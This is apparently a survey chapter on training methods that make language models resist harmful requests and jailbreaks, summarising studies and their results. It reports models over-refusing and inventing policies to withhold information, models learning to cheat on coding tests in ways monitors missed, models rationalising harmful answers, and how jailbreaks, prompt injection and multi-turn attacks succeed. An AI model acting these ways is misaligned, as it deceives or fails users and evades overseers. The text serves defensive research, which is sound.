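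OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. For each safety-related prompt x, it puts the relevant part of its written policy, s, in the system prompt, and the model writes reasoning z that refers to the policy, followed by an answer y. A reward model that can read the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model with the loss

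−log π(z, y | x), where z and y came from π₀(z, y | s, x).

This resembles context distillation, except that the model also learns to reproduce the reasoning. Since the prompt omits the policy s, the model can do this only by remembering what the policy says. The model is then trained with reinforcement learning, using rewards from the same reward model, which reads the policy. No person writes or labels the answers.

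In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for help avoiding the police and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, identifies the attempt to trick it, and cites the rule against facilitating crime. It then refuses.

In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared the model with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without this kind of reasoning.

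| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to difficult harmful requests | 71.3% | 92.0% |
| Safe answers in toxic conversations from WildChat | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| Safe answers to harmful requests with images | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images answered | 48% | 96% |

On text, o1 was safer and also refused slightly fewer harmless requests, whereas most of the safety fine-tuning described earlier improved one of these and worsened the other. With images, o1 was slightly less safe but refused far fewer harmless requests.

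OpenAI also tested o1 and GPT-4o on four collections of known jailbreaks, including attacks that people had used on ChatGPT. On StrongREJECT, it scored each request only against the most effective tenth of the attack techniques, which is closer to what a determined attacker would achieve than an average over all of them. OpenAI reports that o1 was significantly more robust than GPT-4o, especially on this measure. But the attacks were all static, and *On Deliberative Alignment*, a post by the blogger thezvi, points out that people had designed them against models that don't reason about policies. The two models also differ in much more than safety training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning the rules from the effect of reasoning before answering.

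A model that recalls its rules from memory can also make up rules. An automated monitor checked about 102,000 answers from o1-preview and flagged 0.17% as deceptive. In about half of the flagged cases, the model had made up a policy and then withheld information to comply with it. Similarly, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application because its reasoning classed this as cheating.

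### What later OpenAI models showed

OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3, also learned its safety rules through deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of how this approach could fail. The model fully answered a dry technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance, but when a user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words, it identified the request as being about explosives and refused. The model was reasoning about its policy, but the policy and the rewards depended on what the user seemed to want, which users can hide.

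Yuan and colleagues kept the overall method and changed the reward. For GPT-5, the reward for an answer is

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with s = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1 and earn 0.1, while general advice without the dangerous details might have s = 1 and h = 0.6 and earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows, and the decision depends on what the answer contains.

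In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in this respect. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new reward made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe when it was plainly malicious. It also raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered alternatives instead of just refusing. An attacker searching for weaknesses would be a harder test than these ordinary users' prompts.

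*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in deliberatively aligned models to their base models, so some failures may predate safety training.

### Open models that reason about safety

Other researchers have fine-tuned open reasoning models on similar data. A popular dataset, STAR-1, has 1,000 harmful requests with reasoning about safety and 915 harmless ones to limit over-refusal. *SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used it to fine-tune small models that had learned to reason by training on outputs from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model gave an answer with the highest harm rating, and how often it answered harmless questions.

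| Test | Before training | STAR-1 | STAR-1 with SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 26.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 72.8% | 27.6% | 18.0% |
| Forced openings | 70.2% | 24.0% | 12.4% |
| Attacks over several turns | 42.7% | 48.3% | 39.9% |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 96.8% | 82.6% | 78.2% |

Training models to reason about safety nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests and greatly reduced them for disguised requests made in a single turn, but it did not help against attacks spread over several turns. The multi-turn attacks were replayed from earlier successful attacks, so a live attacker would probably succeed more often.

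Zhou and colleagues noticed that the models usually begin by restating the request, and that the next sentence tends to determine whether the answer will be safe. They took 148 restatements from cases where a jailbreak had worked on the STAR-1 model and showed them to the same model without the original prompts. It classified 80.4% of the requests as unsafe, so the restatement often contained enough information for the model to identify the request as unsafe, but the model still complied. SafeKey adds two training objectives to correct this. The first trains a small classifier to predict from the model's internal signals whether the request is safe. The second trains the model to write the crucial next sentence from its restatement, with the user's prompt hidden.

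In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several reasoning models 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak and looked for signs in the reasoning that the model had noticed a risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had noticed the risk and complied anyway, which they call self-jailbreaking. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%.

In 57% to 59% of self-jailbreaks, the model's reasoning treated adding a warning as enough to make a harmful answer acceptable. These models seem to have learned to mention risks without learning when to decline. In 37% to 41%, the reasoning reinterpreted the request as innocent, for instance by supposing that someone asking how to build a bomb might be a student.

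Mao and colleagues' remedy corrects only the part of the reasoning that goes wrong. One version rewrites that part, while the other keeps it and adds a self-check that reaches a safer conclusion. In the second version, the model trains only on the self-check and the final answer, so it does not learn to imitate the mistake. The table compares both versions with four other open methods on Qwen3 8B. The first two columns show attack success rates, and the last shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

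| Training | WildJailbreak | PAIR prompts | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 38.8% | 81.7% | 57.3% |
| SafeChain | 36.8% | 70.7% | 52.3% |
| SafePath | 22.8% | 42.7% | 55.6% |
| STAR-1 | 20.0% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| SafeKey | 8.5% | 13.2% | 41.9% |
| Rewritten reasoning | 9.2% | 28.1% | 56.8% |
| Added self-check | 8.0% | 26.8% | 54.3% |

SafeKey resisted PAIR prompts best but lost 15 points on the science questions. The two new versions kept most of the model's reasoning ability. However, they used 15,000 harmful requests, compared with 1,000 in STAR-1, which may explain some of their advantage in safety. The PAIR prompts apparently came ready-made from JailbreakBench, so these rates probably understate how often the attack would succeed if it adapted to each model.

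Reasoning about safety also works less well when a request's harmful aim is spread across several passages. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested SafePath and STAR-1 on harmful aims that the model had to piece together from fragments of a long text. Both methods always produced safe answers when the aim appeared in one place, but when it was scattered, 18% of the SafePath model's answers and 45% of the STAR-1 model's were unsafe.

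### Open Character Training

Principles can also describe the assistant's character. In Open Character Training, Maiya and colleagues defined each of 11 personas with first-person statements ("I am…"), whereas Anthropic's early principles were instructions for choosing between answers. The humorous persona, for example, is not afraid to tease gently. Other personas are sarcastic, poetic or devoted to the flourishing of humanity.

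The first stage of training uses DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers questions in character with the statements in its system prompt. The smaller model answers the same questions without the statements. DPO treats the larger model's answer as the better one, so the smaller model learns the persona by moving away from its own usual style.

In the second stage, the DPO-trained model writes about itself. It gives 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts for reflection, such as one asking for a long biography that covers its beliefs and values. It also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself in the same persona. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts then adds details that the original statements left out. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant made up a laid-back meaning for the letters of its name.

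To test how deeply the personas had taken hold, Maiya and colleagues gave each model 500 ordinary prompts, then repeated them with eight different instructions to stop role-playing and answer as its real self. A classifier had to guess from each answer which of the 11 personas had produced it. The researchers scored the guesses with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of guesses of a given persona that are correct and R is the share of that persona's answers that the classifier finds. A score of 1 is perfect, and a low score means that the persona had faded.

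Models given a persona by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard helpful assistant. Activation steering held up much better on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but did poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. The full training method had the highest average score. Its answers were also more coherent than steered ones, which sometimes exaggerated the persona until they made little sense.

In a second test, the original model gave the first answer in its normal voice, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table shows the F1 scores for these follow-up answers.

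| Model | DPO only | DPO and reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Reflection clearly made the personas more persistent. However, the researchers did not vary the amount or source of the text, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

Both tests measure whether a character persists, not whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a sarcastic assistant that complies sarcastically with a dangerous request gets a high score. The eight instructions and the follow-up question were fixed, so no one searched for better ways to break the personas.

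### Rewarding a trained character for misbehaving

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) studies how well a trained character survives reinforcement learning that rewards the opposite behaviour. Training can do this by accident, for example when a coding task has a faulty test that a model can pass by cheating.

Researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. They included the last two because the model had no such preferences beforehand, which made it easy to measure what it had learned. Training combined most of the methods covered so far. They trained the model first on invented documents about the constitution, then on answers it had written with the constitution in its prompt, and finally with reinforcement learning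 in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers against the rules.

The character-trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. When the researchers rewrote harmful requests as mathematics problems, the original model gave harmful answers 8% of the time, and the character-trained models did so less often. Neither the original nor the trained models gave harmful answers to the plain requests.

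Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests in this mathematical form, while still penalising them for answering plain ones. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new disguised requests, compared with 60% for the character-trained models. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. When training continued to reward following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate rose more slowly but still reached 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm took about as long to change as the other character-trained models, so the delay did not come from that rule.

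The models differed mainly in how they explained themselves. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models' reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, such as that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34%, and its reasoning often treated the request as an ordinary calculation. Reminding the character-trained models of their constitution did not restore their refusals.

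In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of new tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. On some software tasks, AI monitors detected fewer of the character-trained models' cheats, apparently because those models cheated where it was harder to detect.

The constitution's effects lasted better in areas that the new rewards did not target. After learning to cheat at coding, character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original on written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases. After learning to answer disguised requests, they told barely more lies than before, while the original model told more. The cheese preference also mostly survived. But the preference for America often faded, even under further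 training that did not oppose it. Every model also took more harmful actions as an agent after learning to answer disguised requests.

These results concern resistance to further training. Any attacker in this setting would control the rewards, which a user who can only write prompts does not. The rewards were also deliberately extreme. Half of the prompts in the first experiment carried the disguise, and every coding task in the second allowed cheating. All the models came from one 20-billion-parameter model.

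### Do reasons generalise better than refusals?

Many of these methods assume that a model that understands why it should refuse will handle unfamiliar requests better than one trained only on examples of refusals. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) starts from the observation that training on plain refusals generalises poorly to new jailbreaks. But developers can teach reasons by explaining the rules in a constitution, including explanations in example answers, or training the model to reason before it decides whether to refuse, and the evidence differs for each approach.

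Results conflict on whether explaining the rules in a constitution helps. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that explaining the values behind a rule made models much less likely to reinterpret it to justify a harmful action. Khursheed and colleagues compared three constitutions. One gave only the rules, another justified the rules by the constitution's own authority, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The choice of constitution made little difference to harmful answers, cheating or motivated reasoning, before or after the opposing rewards.

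The reasons tested in Khursheed and colleagues' study may have been poor. Their third constitution tells the model to avoid harm mainly because other countries will not adopt American AI they don't trust. It is easy to argue that one private answer won't affect that trust. A constitution that explained what harm does to the people who suffer it might hold up better, though the study did not try one. All three models also practised reasoning about their rules during training, so even the one given only rules had learned more than a set of refusals. The study ran training only once for each constitution, which makes small differences hard to detect.

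Including explanations in example answers has helped most when nobody is attacking the model. In Anthropic's tests of blackmail and sabotage, training on examples with ethical reasoning reduced misaligned actions far more than the same amount of training on examples that showed good behaviour without the reasoning. Kim and Kim found that training on reasons gave almost no benefit against jailbreak-style requests, though it made the model much less likely to refuse harmless ones.

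Kim and Kim's model gave its reasons as part of the answer, when it had in effect already decided. A model that reasons about safety before answering has a chance to work out what the user really wants from a disguised request. This may be why o1 resisted known jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, and why the STAR-1 models did much better against single disguised prompts than the models they started from. None of these comparisons included the same reasoning model trained to refuse the same requests without giving reasons, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reasons and how much any safety training would have produced.

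Reasoning before answering also lets a model make excuses. When Mao and colleagues' models gave unsafe answers, they had usually identified the danger first, and the character-trained models in Khursheed and colleagues' study used the rules they had learned to argue for exceptions. But these excuses are written out, so a developer can use a monitor to check for them before the answer reaches the user.

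## Training on attacks and on internal representations

The methods described so far mostly aim at good behaviour in general, and any resistance to attack is a side effect. Developers can also target resistance directly, either by training the model on attacks or by changing the internal signals that lead to harmful answers.

### Training on disguised requests

In adversarial training on text, developers collect or generate prompts that get past the model's refusals, pair each one with a good answer, fine-tune the model on the pairs, and then attack the new model to find more prompts for the next round.

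WildJailbreak, which many researchers use to test models on disguised requests, is also a dataset for training models to handle them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the paper that introduced it, took about 17,000 prompts from real chatbot logs that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 identified about 5,700 distinct tactics in these prompts. Language models then rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven random tactics each, and filters removed rewrites that had lost the harmful aim.

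The full set has 262,000 prompts with answers, in four types: plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble the plain harmful ones, and harmless requests written like jailbreaks. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on 300,000 general examples, with or without 200,000 from WildJailbreak. They also tried leaving out some types. The first three columns show attack success rates.

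| Safety data added | Plain requests (HarmBench) | Disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | Jailbreak templates from another source | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
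| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain harmful requests did little to make the model refuse disguised ones, so ordinary refusal data is not enough. The harmless examples mattered just as much, because without them the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Training on all four types of data had little effect on general ability. Compared with the model trained on none of them, the resulting model scored slightly higher on one test of conversation and slightly lower on another.

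The 1.7% rate comes from test prompts generated by the same process as the training data. On templates from another source, the rate was eight times as high, and both tests use fixed prompts.

Developers can also automate the search for attacks during training, as R2D2 does with GCG, the gradient-based search for strings. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared a Mistral 7B model trained this way with the standard Mistral chat model. The training mostly improved resistance to the attack it used. GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against the R2D2 model and 88.7% against the standard one, while PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 59.9% and 69.5% of the time.

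Another kind of adversarial training starts the model partway through a harmful answer and teaches it to stop. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, did this with only 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The loss is

−0.2 log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − 0.8 log π(y′ | x′),

where x is the harmful request, k is the number of tokens of the harmful answer already in place, and x′ and y′ are an ordinary prompt and answer. Half the time k is zero, and otherwise it is a random number up to 100. On Llama 3 8B, attacks that forced the first ten tokens of an answer fell from 81.5% success to 0.6%. Attacks that changed only the prompt became less successful too. The most effective of them fell from 23% to 6.6%.

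### Trick questions that are not about safety

Developers cannot list every possible disguise for a jailbreak in advance. In *Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Huawei tried to make models more wary in general by training them on 72,000 "cunning" questions from a Chinese online forum. One asks whether a wallet getting lighter after shopping means its owner is healthier. Each question invites a plausible but mistaken reading, and the researchers hoped that a model trained to avoid such readings would also recognize jailbreaks that look innocent.

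They trained each model by on-policy distillation from a frozen copy of itself, whose prompt included a note explaining the trap. Some models then received ordinary safety fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, half of them harmless and none of them jailbreaks. The first figure in the table is the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, counting controversial answers as successes, and the second is the share of harmless XSTest questions the model refused.

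| Model | Neither | Trick questions | Safety examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 83%, 4.8% | 72%, 4.4% | 83%, 7.6% | 73%, 8.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 82%, 4.0% | 64%, 2.0% | 74%, 7.0% | 53%, 9.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77%, 4.0% | 47%, 2.0% | 65%, 6.0% | 41%, 8.0% |

On this benchmark, trick questions helped more than safety examples and also reduced over-refusal. On another set of jailbreaks, Strata-Sword, the safety examples helped more, and combining the two worked best on all three models. The trick questions lowered scores on a coding test by about five and seven points on the first two models. The gain was much smaller on top of a stronger safety method, where the average attack success rate fell only from 17.4% to 15.1%.

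The traps may not have caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues trained each model once and had no comparison model distilled in the same way on ordinary questions. Just under 1% of the trick questions also touched on safety, and they did not test the effect of removing those questions.

In their analysis of the models' reasoning, models that had seen the trick questions were no better after safety training at working out what a disguised request was asking for, so "wariness" may be the wrong word for what they learned. They were, however, 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to let a safety rule decide their response before planning a harmful answer. Mao and colleagues' models failed at this step, noticing a danger and then complying anyway.

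Wang and colleagues also give a simplified theory of when such training should transfer. A disguise changes the surface of a request but not its meaning, so a robust model's internal representation should barely move. In their model, the average movement is at most

ρ (a cos θ + L sin θ).

Here ρ is the size of the surface change, and θ measures how different in kind it is from the changes seen in training. With successful training, a is small, but L, the sensitivity to unfamiliar changes, may stay large. For a familiar kind of disguise, θ is 0° and the limit is ρa. For an entirely new kind, θ is 90° and the limit is ρL, so the training guarantees no protection. The researchers did not measure θ for real jailbreaks, so the formula helps explain why the risk exists but can't be used to predict how large it is.

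### Consistency training

Many models refuse a plain harmful request but answer the same request when it is disguised. Consistency training uses the model's response to the plain request to correct its response to the disguised one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this method at Google.

In the first version, the model answers the plain request x, and its answer y becomes the target for the disguised request x′. The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning,

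−log π(y | x′), where y came from π₀(y | x).

The second version ignores the answer and works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. The loss is the average of

‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

over the model's layers and over the final tokens that the two prompts share, where h₀ and h are the activations of the original model and the model in training.

The researchers disguised HarmBench requests in several ways. For each model, they kept 830 to 1,330 cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

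| Training | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Consistent answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Consistent activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| DPO on the same prompts | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| SFT on an older model's refusals | 12.6% | 85.1% |

Training the model to answer consistently cut successful attacks by 90%, but DPO did equally well, and both methods made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out the harmless examples that developers usually add, so a real training run could probably reduce these refusals. The tests mixed familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, so it is hard to tell how well the training works on new ones.

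The main attraction of consistency training is that developers don't have to rewrite an old dataset when they change their policy on what to refuse, because the model's new answers to plain requests automatically become the new targets. But the method can only spread behaviour the model already has, so if the model answers a plain request badly, it will learn to answer the disguised version badly too.

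### Ranking instructions by source

Prompt injection needs a different remedy because the harmful instruction comes from a web page or document, not from the user. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the problem to an operating system that lets any program run with full privileges. It proposes training the model to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

Developers write or generate examples of conflicting instructions, such as a document that tells the model to ignore the user's request for a summary, and train the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction. OpenAI's version had three levels of privilege and trained GPT-3.5 with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so it adds to RLHF more than it replaces it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the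 ranking to five levels and uses a form of DPO in which the loss depends on how serious a violation is.

Ranking protects a model only if the software around it labels each source correctly. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), attackers have made text from an outside tool look as though it came from a more trusted source. The training then helps the attacker, because the model has learned to give more weight to text labelled as more trusted. Ranking is also less relevant to an ordinary jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, unless the developer's rules rank above the user's and cover the request.

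### Latent adversarial training

A disguise affects the answer only through the activations it produces. Latent adversarial training therefore skips the search for prompts and attacks the activations directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into two parts: f turns a prompt x into activations, and g turns activations into an answer. Each step of training has two stages:

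1. Find a small change δ to the activations that makes a harmful answer most likely, by minimising loss(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer) with the size of δ limited.
2. Keep δ in place and adjust the model's weights to minimise loss(g(f(x) + δ), refusal).

The search for δ is quick because activations are continuous numbers that an algorithm can adjust gradually, whereas GCG has to swap one token for another. The researchers applied δ at four layers and mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general ability.

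One study compared standard refusal training on Llama 3 8B with a version that added attacks on the model's activations and input embeddings. PAIR succeeded 8.9% of the time against the original model, 14.3% after refusal training alone and 3.3% with the added attacks. In the same order, the success rates were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9% for GCG, and 48.8%, 13.5% and 6.8% for attacks that force the opening words of the model's reply. The model trained with the added attacks still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but it scored 61.3% on a general knowledge test, down from 63.8% for the original model.

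On Llama 2, this training took nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to break their Llama 3 model by hand and succeeded, though they found it fairly difficult.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, make the model unable to continue a harmful answer rather than teaching it to refuse. The training data has two parts: harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, and text on which the model should not change, including ordinary conversations and existing refusals.

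On harmful text, training pushes the model's activations to point in a direction unrelated to their original one. On the other text, it keeps them where they were. The loss is

c₁ max(0, cos(h₀(x₁), h(x₁))) + c₂ ‖h₀(x₂) − h(x₂)‖,

where x₁ is harmful text, x₂ is text to preserve, and h₀ and h are the activations before and during training. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations are (1, 0) and the new ones (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and training continues to turn them. At (0, 1) it is 0, and the first term stops having any effect. Over the course of training, c₁ falls by half and c₂ rises from zero to meet it.

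A model trained this way may begin a harmful answer and then break down into gibberish. Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench requests, both plain and with nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training. The average success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the rate for forced openings fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. On Mistral 7B, GCG succeeded 11.2% of the time against circuit breakers, slightly more often than against R2D2, while PAIR succeeded 23.3% of the time, much less often than against R2D2.

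Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%, but the models refused more often in ordinary user conversations. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, which gives developers of open models another reason for caution.

### Activation steering

Activation steering adjusts the same internal signals while the model is running, without changing its weights. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, describe the usual recipe. A developer records the activations for two contrasting sets of text, for example text where the model refuses and text where it complies, and takes the difference between their averages, v. At chosen layers, the software then replaces the activations h with

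h + c v,

where c sets the strength. The developer can change c at any time or switch the steering off.

If c is too small, attacks still work, and if it is too large, the model writes badly or refuses too much. In the experiment with 4chan data, strong steering made GCG much less successful but somewhat reduced the model's language ability. In their own design, Wong and colleagues try to limit the damage by steering only a few layers, and only when a prompt seems unsafe. A harmful request disguised as a safe one could presumably get past that check.

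Anyone with access to the model's internals can also steer it away from refusing. Zou and colleagues found that this attack succeeded 91.2% of the time against the ordinary Llama 3 8B and 8.7% against the version with circuit breakers.

### Do these methods stop only known attacks?

The usual objection to adversarial training is that it protects only against the attacks in the training data. R2D2's results support this, and WildJailbreak's do to some extent. Zou and colleagues reply that endlessly varied attacks all aim for a well-defined set of harmful outputs, so a method that covers those outputs should work whatever the prompt looks like.

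Their own tests largely support this, but when they trained circuit breakers on a single category of harm, such as cybercrime, protection was strong in that category and often weaker in others. A developer who targets outputs therefore still has to anticipate every kind of harm, even without having to predict every attack.

These models were much more vulnerable when people attacked them over several turns of conversation. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers, who had up to 30 minutes per attempt and could see only the model's replies. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests. They succeeded on 51.7% of the requests against circuit breakers and 75.4% against latent adversarial training, compared with 8.3% and 10.0% for six automated single-turn attacks combined. Against Cygnet, which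 combines circuit breakers with related methods, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although several automated attacks had never succeeded in Zou and colleagues' tests.

Li and colleagues did not give their red teamers an undefended model, so these figures don't show how much harder the defences made the attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) makes that comparison, using an automated attack and ten harmful requests. The attack succeeded 54.2% of the time against circuit breakers, only slightly less often than against the original model. Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, but if their method responded purely to harmful content, the number of turns should not have mattered so much.

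The human testers also noticed a problem that was largely absent from the benchmark results. One complained that the model with circuit breakers produced gibberish in response to certain words, which made normal conversation impossible.

Adding examples of multi-turn attacks to the training data helps models resist them. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained Llama 3 8B on such examples using several methods. The over-refusal figures in the table are averages over four benchmarks.

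| Training | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Over-refusal | Coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.5% | 34% | 9% | 59.2% |
| SFT | 19.5% | 8% | 37% | 54.3% |
| DPO | 17.5% | 14% | 27% | 58.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 10% | 35% | 59.8% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 10% | 15% | 59.8% |

Once the training data included multi-turn attacks, circuit breakers resisted them slightly better than DPO and about as well as SFT, and they preserved coding ability better than SFT. All three made the model refuse far more harmless requests. X-Boundary adds a third term to the circuit-breaker loss,

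max(0, cos(h(refusal), h₀(harmless look-alike))),

which keeps the activations for refusals apart from those for harmless requests on sensitive subjects. This removed most of the extra over-refusal without making the attacks more successful.

The training examples came from the same earlier work as ActorAttack, so the improvement against Crescendo, which was developed separately, is better evidence that the protection extends to new multi-turn attacks. But Lu and colleagues achieved this improvement by adding multi-turn attacks to the training data, and targeting harmful outputs was supposed to make that unnecessary.

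## Why prompts can bring back behaviour that training has made rare

None of the methods described so far stops every attack. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that this is to be expected of any training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it. Their mathematical argument applies to RLHF and most of its alternatives. A second explanation, based on experiments, is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer.

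### A model as a mixture

Wolf and colleagues treat the probability that a model gives to a text s as a mixture of two components:

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s).

P₋ is ill-behaved and P₊ is well-behaved. One can think of them as the model's imitations of the worst and the better parts of its training text. Three quantities describe the mixture:

- α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read a prompt. Alignment training lowers it.
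- β is how easy the components are to tell apart. In a text written by P₋, each new sentence raises ln[P₋(s)/P₊(s)] by at least β on average.
- γ is how bad the ill-behaved component is. Each sentence has a score for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (worst) to +1 (best). The average score of P₋ is never above γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.

A prompt acts as evidence about which component is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved component after a prompt s are

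[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

If an attacker writes n sentences of the kind P₋ would write, the logarithm of these odds is roughly

ln[α / (1 − α)] + βn.

Suppose α is one in a million and β is 1. The log-odds start at −13.8 and rise by 1 with each sentence, so they reach zero (even odds) after about 14 sentences. The weight of the ill-behaved component rises suddenly, from only 0.1% after seven sentences to 99.8% after 20. Making α a million times smaller only doubles the number of sentences needed for even odds, to about 28.

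The main theorem states that a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average score to within ε of γ. In the example, with ε at 0.1, that is about 18 sentences. This is an upper limit, and shorter prompts may work too. Under one further assumption, most prompts sampled from P₋ work if they are long enough, so the attacker doesn't need to find a rare one.

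### System prompts, conversations and best-of-n selection

Three more theorems cover common safeguards. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour is evidence for P₊, and the attacker has to outweigh that evidence. The attack length at which the theorem guarantees success therefore grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

In a conversation, the model's own replies count as evidence too. If the attacker's first message is too short, the model will probably refuse, and the refusal makes later refusals more likely. The attacker then has to write enough to outweigh everything the model has said. This assumes that the model's replies keep coming from the well-behaved component, so an attacker who gets a slightly bad reply early on might need less text than the theorem suggests.

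Best-of-n selection with a perfect scoring model fails only if every sample is harmful. The attacker therefore has to make the weight of P₊ about n times smaller, which takes another (ln n)/β sentences. For 16 samples and a β of 1, that is about three. This is little extra work for an attacker who knows what to write, although best of 16 was the hardest type of model to attack in the 2022 red-teaming study.

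### Experiments on Llama 2

Nobody can extract the ill-behaved component from a model, so Wolf and colleagues made stand-ins. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, each on statements expressing one bad behaviour, such as disagreeableness or hostility to immigration. They then prompted the original chat model with text sampled from each copy.

As the prompts got longer, the chat model's output probabilities converged on those of the badly behaved copy. For disagreeableness, the researchers estimated from the early part of this trend that the model would start giving disagreeable answers after about three sentences of prompting, and it did so at around that length. Adding a default aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The researchers classified the answers by hand, judging only the first sentence of each.

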